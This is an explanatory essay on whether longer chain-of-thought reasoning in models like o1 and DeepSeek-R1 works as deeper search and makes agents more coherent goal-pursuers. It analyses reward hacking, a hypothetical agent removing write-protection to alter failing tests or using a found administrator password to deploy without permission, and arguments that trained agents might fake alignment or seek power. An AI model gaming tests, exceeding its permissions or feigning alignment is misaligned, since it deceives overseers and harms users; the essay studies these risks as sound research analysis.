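# Longer reasoning in language models as deeper search, and whether it makes agents more coherent in pursuing goals

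## How reasoning models are trained and run

A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and other leading developers followed within about a year.

A reasoning model can be described as searching when it generates options, judges them with an evaluator it has learned, and keeps the best. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that o1 and DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, behave in ways consistent with a search that runs inside a single stream of text. If they are right, longer reasoning is deeper search. Whether this description is accurate, and whether deeper search makes an agent more coherent in pursuing goals, so that its actions steer toward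 the same end across varied situations, both depend on details of how developers train these models and how people run them.

### From predicting text to chains of thought

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. Training on ordinary text adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

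Some questions are hard to answer this way in one go. Xiang and colleagues give the example of evaluating

(x² − 1)(x + 1) / (x³ − x) − 1/x, at x = π.

The expression simplifies to 1, and a school student can show it in a few lines. Yet GPT-4o and Claude, two strong models of the time, got it wrong every time when they answered directly. Such models do considerably better when told to "think step by step". Xiang and colleagues favour the explanation that each intermediate line becomes input for the next, so a chain of thought lets the model do far more computation to reach the final answer than a direct reply would.

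Chain-of-thought prompting was common well before o1, and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* described the new models as a specialised extension of it. The difference is that OpenAI trained the chain of thought itself. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%.

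By late 2026, this is the usual way to build a leading model. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, cite reasoning models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic, xAI and the Qwen team. OpenAI now lists o1 as deprecated. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, describe two main ways that deployed systems improve, by using extra computation when answering and by updating their stored state.

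### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best example because DeepSeek published the recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started in effect from a pure text predictor, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. It then ran a simple loop in which the current model made 16 attempts at each question, each consisting of a chain of thought followed by a final answer. A program checked the final answers, comparing them with a reference answer in mathematics and running the code against test cases in programming. For a mathematics problem, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. A second reward, of equal weight, depended only on whether the attempt had the required format, so the reasoning itself was not graded.

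The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the 16 attempts with one another. It gives attempt i an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right. Ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore depends on questions that the model solves some of the time. To keep training stable, a clipping rule limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference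 copy, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps.

If a model makes a mistake in its chain of thought, detects it, backtracks and reaches the right answer, the training update reinforces the whole attempt, including the backtracking. This is a plausible reason why checking and revising became more common without anyone rewarding them directly.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also lengthened steadily, although the reward had no term for length. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. Part of this pattern came from a change at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Both accuracy and length jumped at that point. The use of "wait" spiked after about step 8,000, close enough to the change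 that the two are hard to separate.

Longer responses did not by themselves improve accuracy either. In DeepSeek's early runs with smaller models, responses also grew longer, but they became repetitive and AIME scores hardly moved. The web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have had examples of careful reasoning to build on. To test this, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1, with reinforcement learning. It scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning only revived what o1 had already written, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour was latent in the base model.

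DeepSeek-R1 went through further training stages. Before its main reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on thousands of chains of thought that annotators and another model had rewritten in a conversational, first-person style. DeepSeek cautions that R1's vivid reasoning style mostly reflects this engineering, so phrases like "I should try another approach" in its output are partly a product of the style it was trained on.

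Rewarding only outcomes allows reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how success is measured, without doing the intended task. For example, if a checker tests a sorting program on only three lists, a program that recognises those lists and prints stored answers will pass without being able to sort. When DeepSeek trained with a learned model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. It therefore used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, and in R1's final stage it used the preference-based scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Rules cover fewer tasks, and DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because a program could not easily check whether they were correct.

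### Search, depth and evaluators

Someone simplifying the expression in the algebra problem above can multiply out the numerator, rewrite the denominator x³ − x as x(x² − 1), or substitute a decimal for π straight away. Search means generating several such options, scoring them, and keeping or extending the best. The evaluator is whatever does the scoring. A crude one might give higher scores to expressions with fewer symbols.

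Depth is how many steps or options the search considers before it chooses. When the search looks one move ahead, the crude evaluator gives a better score to multiplying out the numerator, which saves a few symbols, than to the new denominator, which adds some. When the search looks two moves ahead, it reaches the step where the new denominator allows x² − 1 to cancel, leaving (x + 1)/x. One more step, subtracting 1/x, gives 1. The extra depth made up for the crudeness of the evaluator, which stayed the same.

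The same evaluator rewards illegal moves that lower the symbol count, such as striking out the "− 1/x". It also has very little breadth, meaning the range of situations and kinds of option that it can score sensibly. Counting symbols can help with algebra, but not with choosing a flight or judging whether a geometry proof is on track. An evaluator that could judge all of these would have great breadth. Depth is useful to a general-purpose agent only if the evaluator can sensibly score the options that the search finds.

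A verifier is usually a separate trained model that judges whether a solution, or a single step, is correct. In self-verification, the model checks its own work within the chain of thought. For example, it simplifies an expression, substitutes x = 2 to check the result, gets 9/6 − 1/2 = 1, and continues. Researchers can replace a separate verifier and measure its errors directly. With self-verification, they have to infer how the model evaluates its work from what it writes and does, and the model may miss errors for the same reasons it made them.

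DeepSeek abandoned two of the outside evaluators it tried in training R1. One was a model that scored each reasoning step. It ran into trouble because steps in general reasoning have no clear boundaries, unfinished steps are hard to judge, and the scorer invited reward hacking. The other was part of Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that explores branches and estimates how promising each one is. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess position, and DeepSeek could not train an estimator good enough to guide the choice of branches. So when R1 answers a question by itself, any evaluator it uses is internal, and experiments are needed to determine whether its chain of thought works as a search.

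### One long chain or many attempts

Test-time compute is computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. There are two basic ways to use more of it. In parallel sampling, the model makes n independent attempts, and a rule such as majority vote or best-of-n combines them. Best-of-n returns the attempt that an evaluator scores highest. In sequential reasoning, later work builds on earlier work, either within one longer chain or through a series of revised answers. The two methods are easy to combine. For example, o1's score on the AIME rose from 74% to 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and to 93% when a learned scorer ranked 1,000 samples.

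Researchers still dispute whether parallel or sequential sampling makes better use of a given amount of computation. Gu and colleagues found that parallel sampling did better on mathematics and programming problems when both methods produced the same number of solutions. Giving the sequential runs the same voting or selection rule did not close the gap. Long inputs did not explain it either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 62 to 63% on the programming set with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in the prompt. But the sequential runs explored less. A model that could see its earlier answers thought for much less time about the next one, and sometimes reproduced the old solution word for word. These results concern models answering a problem again, and a model that has not yet committed to an answer may behave differently.

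*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) comes closer to testing a single chain. With a fixed budget of 16,000 tokens, several shorter chains gave about 22% higher accuracy than one chain that the experimenters kept extending with prompts to wait and think more. In contrast, *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports an advantage for sequential refinement at matched compute across several open models. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), the result depends on the benchmark. Eight attempts without reasoning beat one attempt with it by 1.3 percentage points on one set of programming problems, lost by 1.3 on another, and came within 0.2 on a third.

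Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different things, and training makes a larger difference than any of these margins. GPT-4o, which has no training in long reasoning, improved only from 9.3% to 13.4% on the AIME when DeepSeek took a vote among 64 of its answers. R1 scored 79.8% with single attempts, and voting raised this to 86.7%. Long reasoning improved R1's accuracy in a way that repeated attempts could not for GPT-4o, but voting still corrected some of R1's mistakes.

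Current systems commonly let the user or developer set a thinking budget, the amount of reasoning a model is told or allowed to do on one task. The budget may be a cap on the number of tokens, which cuts the reasoning off at the limit, or a coarse level of effort, which works only to the extent that the model has been trained to respond to it. Even without a budget, the amount of reasoning varies between problems. R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on the simpler problems in a set from 2024 mathematics competitions, and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

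### What "longer" can mean

People use "longer reasoning" for three changes that have different effects. More reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, and so how it tends to behave on every later task. A larger thinking budget lets the same model write more without changing its parameters. A longer task takes more steps to finish, whatever the model and the budget. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy against training compute and against thinking time, and it rose with both.

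Results for one sense of "longer reasoning" may not hold for another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested tasks that run over many turns, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. It applied voting at every turn to a model without a chain of thought, with as many tokens as the same model would have used for thinking. Voting helped only slightly and fell far short of thinking, even though it is highly competitive on single mathematics questions.

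Chain length varies with both training and task difficulty. Reinforcement learning lengthened R1-Zero's chains, and a finished model writes longer chains on harder problems. If longer chains are found to accompany more erratic or more determined behaviour, the difficulty of the task could be causing both. To isolate the effect of the thinking budget, an experimenter has to give one model the same task with different budgets. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o, or R1 on easy questions with R1 on hard ones, does not do this.

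## The argument from deeper search to goal pursuit

If a long chain of thought is a search, a larger thinking budget lets a model find options that it would otherwise miss. That alone would not make it more coherent in pursuing goals. A student who spends longer on each exam question gets more of them right without acquiring any overall aim. For deeper search to produce steadier goal pursuit, four things have to be true of the model:

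1. It spends the extra reasoning on generating and comparing options.
2. It compares them with an evaluator broad enough to score its own possible actions in many kinds of situation.
3. The evaluator ranks outcomes the same way across prompts, across repeated samples and over time.
4. The option it chooses controls what it does.

If all four hold, an agent that searches more deeply should steer the world toward the same end more reliably, because it finds more routes to the outcomes it ranks highly and keeps to that ranking when circumstances change. If its ranking changes from one prompt to the next, deeper search makes it better at pursuing a different end each time.

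The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out similar conditions in an essay on when AI systems would seek power in ways their designers did not intend. In his account, an AI must be able to search over plans and choose among them by some criterion, its planning must drive its actions, and its later behaviour must be coherent enough to carry out the plan. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have time.

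### Learned optimizers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a model that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Because the definition concerns a system's internal workings, behaviour alone is not enough to establish whether the system is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle as a result of its designer's search, but it runs no search itself.

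Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the model to compare options, and in their account the search also selects what the model does. The definition does not require a broad evaluator, so a program that searches only over chess moves qualifies. It also does not guarantee that the model ranks options in a stable way. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches can be expected to have a coherent objective. They called this assumption reasonable but conceded in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. A reasoning model could search in their sense and still take its objective from the latest prompt.

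In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo objects that it is hard to say what a human brain represents explicitly, if anything. He adds that the definition does not distinguish a human planner from a procedure that only makes small local improvements. He prefers six traits that come in degrees: awareness of being part of the world, planning, choosing by outcomes, sensitivity to large scales and long periods, internal unity, and flexibility. Traits that come in degrees suit language models better, since each of the four premises could hold on some tasks but not others.

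Hubinger and colleagues also gave a reason to expect learned search in general-purpose systems. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training applies P bits in total, and the model will face N kinds of task that each need a different policy. Building a model that can apply x bits of search while it runs uses up f(x) of the training bits. The optimization that reaches each task is then

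(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide its leftover bits among all N tasks, while the model can apply its whole search to the current task. Suppose each bit of search uses up 50 bits of training. With 10 kinds of task, adding a bit of search takes 5 bits of tuning away from each task and gives back 1, which is a net loss. With 1,000 kinds of task, it takes away only 0.05 bits from each and still gives back 1, which is a net gain.

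This is a toy model, but reasoning models meet several of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues thought would favour learned search. They expected it to be more likely when a model can store intermediate results, which a chain of thought allows, and less likely when training penalises running time. The reward for R1-Zero had no penalty for length. The formula doesn't account for whether training can produce a search algorithm. Training improves a model in small steps, so it may never reach an algorithm that only starts to help once most of its parts are in place.

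### Why depth and breadth work together

A chess engine searches many moves ahead, but it searches only legal moves and scores only chess positions. Searching deeper therefore improves only its chess, and no amount of search would lead it to distract its opponent.

A language model that works as a judge is the opposite case. It can score an email, a proof or a business plan, so it has great breadth, but it scores only the item it is given and generates no alternatives, so it may recognise a bad plan without finding a better one. A script that copies a folder every night has neither depth nor breadth. If the disk fills up, it fails in the same way every night. Ngo's example of a GPS navigator falls in between, since it compares routes and reroutes drivers around congestion but can score only journeys.

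A reasoning agent can propose long sequences of commands, messages and edits, and it may be able to score most of them because it learned from text about almost every subject. It could then find unusual options that the judging model would never come across, and tell which of them would work.

### An agent told to make failing tests pass

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total when a customer combines a discount with a gift card, and two automated tests fail as a result. The owner tells an agent to make the failing tests pass. An honest repair takes five actions: opening the test, finding the function that computes the discount, correcting it, correcting a second function that relied on the old behaviour, and running the tests. The agent could also make the tests pass by altering the test file, which is write-protected. That takes three actions: removing the protection, replacing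 the expected totals with the wrong ones the shop now charges, and running the tests.

Let the evaluator give 1 for success and subtract 0.01 for each action. The agent looks either one action ahead or up to five.

| | Evaluator: "the tests pass" | Evaluator: "the user's problem is solved" |
|---|---|---|
| One action ahead | Neither route is in view | Neither route is in view |
| Five actions ahead | Altering the tests 0.97, repair 0.95 | Altering the tests −0.03, repair 0.95 |

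When the agent looks five actions ahead and cares only that the tests pass, altering the tests becomes its most attractive option. This option beats the repair only by the penalty for two actions. Without that penalty the two options would tie, and the choice might depend on which one the agent generated first. When the agent cares about the user's problem and looks equally far ahead, it prefers the repair, because altering the tests leaves customers paying the wrong total.

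The result also depends on how many actions each route takes. If the agent could edit the file and the tests ran automatically, it could alter the tests in one action, and an agent that cared only about passing tests would do so without deep search. Looking five actions ahead would let it consider the repair too, but it would still alter the tests because that takes fewer actions.

Caring about the user's problem carries a different risk. The problem persists until the corrected code runs in the live shop, so an agent that looks further ahead might find an administrator's password in a configuration file and use it to install the repair without permission. This is an instrumental action, one the agent takes because it helps to reach a further end and not because it is part of the assigned task. The evaluator would have to weigh the missing permission against the benefit to customers.

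An agent can alter tests without having searched at all. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, classes hard-coding the answers to faulty tests as a rote pattern, distinct from pursuing a high score as a goal. Experimenters could help distinguish the two by blocking the usual exploit. An agent that acts from habit is likely to repeat the blocked edit or give up, while one that searches for ways to pass will look for another exploit.

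### Objections to the premises

A model can generate and compare options without considering any outcome in the world. When it tries three ways to factor an expression, it is comparing lines of text. Ngo gives the example of a question-answering system whose plans consist only of solving one subproblem after another. Evidence that a model searches over the lines of a proof therefore does not show that it searches over consequences. A defender of the argument can reply that an agent's text includes commands that change the world, such as one that deletes a file. To choose well between commands, the model has to predict what they will do. This makes the premise about search easier to defend for coding agents than for models that solve mathematics problems.

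The evaluator may be able to judge plans for many different goals because the prompt supplies the goal each time. An agent could get one user to a meeting on time next Thursday and then investigate a scientific question for another. It might plan well in both cases without anything in its parameters that favours punctuality or science. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, uses this example to distinguish pursuing a goal skilfully within one context from having the same goal in every context. If a rat learns to press a lever three steps away, and the lever is then moved to six steps away, we expect the rat to walk six steps. That is good evidence that the rat has a goal in that laboratory, but little evidence of what it pursues elsewhere.

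The essay also reconstructs a reply from remarks by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. According to this reply, something stable must select the agent's actions in both tasks. The essay accepts this, and suggests that the stable criterion could be to carry out the request in a helpful, honest and harmless way. But such a criterion is a standard for judging actions, and does not commit the agent to bringing about any particular state of the world. The objection is convincing against the idea of one goal that spans all tasks, but more depth could still make an agent pursue each assigned goal more reliably.

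The ranking could also shift for the same assignment if small differences in the wording or the sampled text lead the model to adopt a different persona. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic's Hubinger acknowledges that even a very capable model could remain a mixture of aligned and misaligned personas. In a biological parallel from *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an ant with a certain parasite forages for its own survival, but every night it climbs a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it. Each behaviour has a purpose, but no single purpose explains both.

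Redwood Research gives a reason why training might favour a single goal, which is that a pattern of thought that applies in every context gets reinforced in more contexts than a narrower one. But the same essay also describes a kludge of separate motives that together perform just as well in training, so training performance can't be used to distinguish the two. This is the weakest point in the argument, because deeper search does not fix it. If an agent's evaluator keeps shifting, deeper search makes the agent more effective at pursuing different goals without making those goals more consistent.

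Finally, a plan in the chain of thought might not control the action. Carlsmith notes that language models may be able to plan without planning driving their output. Imitation might drive it instead. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that today's language models get their competence largely from imitative learning, whereas brains get theirs from reinforcement learning. If so, an agent that writes out three options and picks one may be reproducing the way engineers write. Against this, reinforcement learning favours chains of thought that lead to correct answers, and reasoning does raise accuracy. This is good evidence that the chain affects the answer, but weaker evidence that comparing options within the chain does, because the gain could come from working out intermediate results.

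### Whether long-horizon training produces consequentialists

Even if some of the premises are false for current models, reinforcement learning on long enough tasks might make them true. On this view, such training produces consequentialists, meaning agents that choose actions based on how good they expect the outcomes to be.

The mechanism is the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. The return for an action at step t adds up the rewards that follow it:

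Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an attempt, so an early action can get credit for a success that comes much later. Suppose an agent has a limited number of actions and can use 20 of them to build a tool that saves one action in every ten from then on. Building the tool isn't worthwhile with 50 actions of work left, because it saves only 5, but with 2,000 left it saves 200, and training will tend to reinforce building it. Money, access and computing power are useful in the same way for almost any long task.

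Hubinger makes this case most fully. He argues that developers have strong commercial reasons to train models for tasks such as running a company, which reward acquiring resources and power. In his view, doing such tasks well requires a coherent agent with long-term goals, so enough training will probably create one, whereas less training only draws out a persona the model already learned from text. He then argues that most such agents would pretend to be aligned to protect their goals, after which rewards for outcomes would no longer correct those goals. In early 2024 he put the chance that this route would be catastrophic at 20 to 25%, the highest of the three routes he considered. In late 2025 he still found it the most concerning, but acknowledged that developers had done little training of this kind and that models largely still drew on existing personas.

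Sceptics accept that long tasks reward planning, but doubt that such tasks create lasting preferences. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* compares a model that follows instructions well with one that also has a long-term goal of its own. Both have to understand the assigned task and plan for it. The long-term goal adds machinery that earns no extra reward, and training pushes against the goal when it competes with the task. A model might also care only about reward within the current attempt, in which case, Redwood Research points out, the length of the attempt limits how far ahead the model has reason to plan.

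Ngo argues that agency is a set of abilities that training has to select for, so a model that learns mainly by answering questions could become highly capable without it. He also expects economic pressure toward more agentic systems. Carlsmith agrees that companies already aim for planning and reliable execution, but sees no strong commercial case for agents that care about an unlimited future. Even a capable planner may have good reasons not to seek power. Carlsmith compares such a planner to an employee who could steal $10 million and weighs the money against keeping her job, her dislike of lying and the chance that the police catch her.

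Current agents do not often act this way in tests. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) counted instrumental behaviour in 86 of 1,680 samples, or 5.1%. This result is compatible with both positions, because Hubinger's argument concerns training that developers had barely begun. There is a strong case that long-horizon training will produce agents that stick to an assigned goal for longer, because it rewards them for doing so, but a much weaker case that it will give them a goal that persists when the assignment changes.

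### What the argument predicts

The predicted effect of a larger thinking budget on reward hacking depends on what the model's evaluator tracks. Hacking should become more common if the evaluator tracks the measured score and the exploit takes several steps to find. It should become rarer if the evaluator tracks what the user wants. Both effects could occur and cancel out in an average over many tasks, so experiments have to vary the budget on the same task and record how hard the exploit is to find.

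Repeated runs of one task should end in more similar results as the reasoning budget grows, even if the agent takes different routes. A model that makes fewer errors will vary less anyway, so the more informative measure is error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. If the argument is right, this share should fall with more reasoning. It should stay high or rise if the ranking differs from run to run, or if more intelligent systems are less coherent, as a rival theory holds.

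If a model has consistent preferences, its choices across differently worded prompts and unrelated tasks should fit one stable ranking of outcomes. The argument predicts that the fit improves with more reasoning. An agent that takes its goal from each prompt could reach the same result every time on a given task, even if its choices across tasks fit no single ranking. Preference consistency is therefore the best of these measurements for distinguishing a lasting goal from skilled instruction-following. It would still not show that the model searches, because fixed habits can also produce consistent choices.

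## What theory says about searching with a flawed evaluator

In the failing-tests example, the evaluator scored every option without error but measured the wrong thing. Learned evaluators also make scoring mistakes, and a deeper search gives those mistakes more chances to determine the result. Researchers have worked out the consequences exactly in two simple settings: programs that look several moves ahead in a game, and best-of-n sampling.

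### Games in which looking further ahead hurts

A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end. It stops after a fixed number of moves, estimates how good each position is, and passes the estimates back to the current position using a rule called minimax. Minimax takes the highest estimate when it is the program's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's. Around 1980, the computer scientists Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found artificial games in which searching deeper this way leads to worse moves, an effect called game-tree pathology.

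Minimax is an optimal strategy when the program knows the true values. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, which dates from the 1980s, points out that this optimality does not extend to estimated values. The highest of several estimates is a poor estimate of the highest value, because it is often one that was too high.

To see how the errors grow, suppose each player always has two moves, every position is either won or lost for the player to move, and only one move from a won position keeps the win. Suppose also that the evaluator has a 10% chance of misjudging each position where the search stops, independently of the others.

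If a position one move above the edge is lost, both moves lose, and the program wrongly calls it won if the evaluator misjudges either of them. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If the position is won, the program misses the win only if the evaluator misjudges the winning move and correctly rejects the other, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. Repeating the arithmetic one level higher gives an error rate of about 17% for both kinds of position. The rates are 26 and 27% after four levels, and 35 and 38% after six. After ten levels, the program calls a won position lost 58% of the time and a lost position lost 64% of the time, so its verdict barely depends on whether the position is won or lost.

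The evaluator can offset this if it is more accurate on positions nearer the end of the game, but the improvement has to be large. According to Abramson, Pearl showed that accuracy must improve by more than 50% with each level to avoid pathology. In the game Pearl devised, two players take turns cutting up a board of random ones and zeros and discarding all but one piece, until a single square decides the winner. Counting the ones evaluates a board fairly accurately, and more so as the board shrinks, but deeper search still made the moves worse on large enough boards.

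### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess positions one move apart tend to be similar. A player who is a queen ahead usually has many moves that keep the advantage, whereas the calculation above included only one. If both moves keep the win, the program overlooks it only when the evaluator misjudges both, so the chance of overlooking it falls from 9% to 1%.

Chess also has early endings, such as checkmates, throughout the tree. Their values are exact, and a deeper search finds more of them. Abramson tested whether exact values matter by giving the board-cutting program a second evaluator, which counted ones as before but also recognised certain patterns that guarantee a win. The new evaluator eliminated the pathology in every case where the plain count had produced it. The evidence comes from experiments on a single game, but it fits Pearl's explanation well.

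Nau and four co-authors reconciled the competing explanations in 2010. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) summarise that work's conclusion in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*: pathology is worst when players have many moves to choose from, when nearby positions differ a lot in value, and when the evaluator can give only a few distinct scores. Coarse scores make pathology worse because they leave moves of different quality tied. The 2010 work also found pathology in certain sub-games of chess, so chess is not entirely free of it.

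Nguyen and Ramanujan then asked whether the problem extends to Monte Carlo tree search, the method that DeepSeek tried and abandoned for R1. The usual version searches more often through moves that have done well so far, and scores each move by averaging the results of everything explored beneath it. They generated artificial games with an adjustable "critical rate", the chance that a move other than the designated best one gives up a won position. For each setting, they created 500 games and ran the search for 10 to 100,000 steps.

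When every wrong move was fatal, longer searches chose worse moves at every setting Nguyen and Ramanujan tried. At a critical rate of 0.9, the effect was clearest when players had many moves and the search spread its effort evenly, and at 0.5 it almost vanished. They also proved that longer searches can choose worse moves even with a perfect evaluator. If the search explores broadly enough, the proportion of winning positions far below a good move approaches the proportion far below a bad one, so the two moves' average scores become indistinguishable. The proof requires an extreme preference for exploration, but much milder settings produced the effect in the experiments. The evaluators in those experiments gave finely graded scores, which suggests that the effect doesn't require coarse scoring.

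In about 40 to 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed who was winning. But this rate varies from position to position, and later in the game it is usually either very high or very low. In the artificial games that showed the strongest pathology, the rate was high at every turn.

How a program combines its estimates also matters. *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax* (Nau, Purdom and Tzeng, 2013), another paper from the 1980s, compared minimax with a rule that lies between minimax and treating the estimates as independent probabilities. On 1,600 random boards of the board-cutting game, with both players looking eight moves ahead, the intermediate rule won 77% of the paired games in which the choice of rule decided the outcome. Minimax did markedly better in Othello, however, so no single rule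 was best for every game and evaluator.

### Best-of-n with well-behaved errors

An agent working on a user's request usually has no opponent, so its search doesn't alternate between taking the highest and lowest values. It still tends to pick options that the evaluator overrates. Best-of-n sampling isolates this tendency, with n in place of search depth.

The mathematics is easier with percentiles than with raw scores. Let u be an answer's rank under the evaluator, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the best of n has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far selection has moved the output from the original model. It is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable selection has made them:

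KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7, so even with 60,000 samples it reaches only about 10.

Suppose an answer's true value and the evaluator's error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator's score is their sum. The highest of 4, 16 or 64 draws from a standard normal averages 1.03, 1.77 or 2.34. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score among that many answers averages 1.46, 2.50 or 3.31. Because value and error vary equally, on average half of that score is true value and half is error, so the top-scoring answer is worth about 0.73, 1.25 or 1.66.

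When a search picks the highest-scoring of n candidates, the evaluator overrates the winner by more as n grows, but the winner still gets better on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general result. If the evaluator's errors are independent and normal, expected true value rises linearly with the score, with a slope equal to the share of the score's variance that comes from true value. More noise in the evaluator makes this slope smaller but never negative.

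### Adding rare exploits

Now let 1% of samples be exploits, which the evaluator always ranks first and whose true value is −3. The sorting program that prints stored answers would be one. If any of the n samples is an exploit, best-of-n returns it. The chance of drawing none is 0.99ⁿ, so the expected value becomes

0.99ⁿ × (value without exploits) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ) × (−3)

| n | Divergence from the original model | Expected true value, no exploits | Chance of at least one exploit | Expected true value, 1% exploits |
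|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.58 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.66 | 47% | −0.55 |

The expected value peaks at about 0.70 with nine samples. Beyond about 40 samples the chosen answer is worse on average than a typical answer, and with unlimited samples its value approaches −3. Making exploits ten times rarer moves the peak to about 60 samples and raises it to 1.37, but the expected value still declines after that.

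An evaluator with no exploitable answers but normal errors three times as large compares almost any pair of answers poorly, and best-of-n with it reaches only 0.33, 0.56 and 0.74. But its results keep improving as n grows, and at n = 64 they are far better than those of the evaluator that is much more accurate on 99% of answers. Whether deeper search helps depends on how the evaluator's errors are distributed, and above all on which answers it scores highest. Average accuracy on ordinary answers may not reflect this at all, because ordinary answers rarely include the ones that an extensive search will select.

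### The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this decline, but collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the truth and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers it preferred. Each small model supplied a proxy reward, the score that selection maximises. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n followed

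R = d(a − bd)

Here a describes how quickly selection improves the result at first, and b how strongly the evaluator's flaws lower it. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 samples. The gain disappears at d = 4, but that takes about 24 million samples, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

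Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also held for up to 60,000 samples. Larger evaluators had a smaller b, so selection could go further before quality fell. A larger answering model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

Independent normal errors cannot make the curve turn down, so the term with b must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the evaluator may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In a broader search, selection pushes the answers outside the range that the evaluator can score sensibly.

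For reinforcement learning against the same evaluators, they fitted a different curve, R = d(a − b log d), with its own values of a and b. Training produced far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in reward. They therefore warn against using divergence to compare how hard two different methods optimise.

More evaluator training data postpones the peak, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, modelled an evaluator trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the divergence allowed, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

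√min(log M, K)

M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so selection can do no better than pick the best of those. Divergence beyond about log M therefore adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. As long as the amount of data is the limit, doubling the gain requires multiplying log M by four, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

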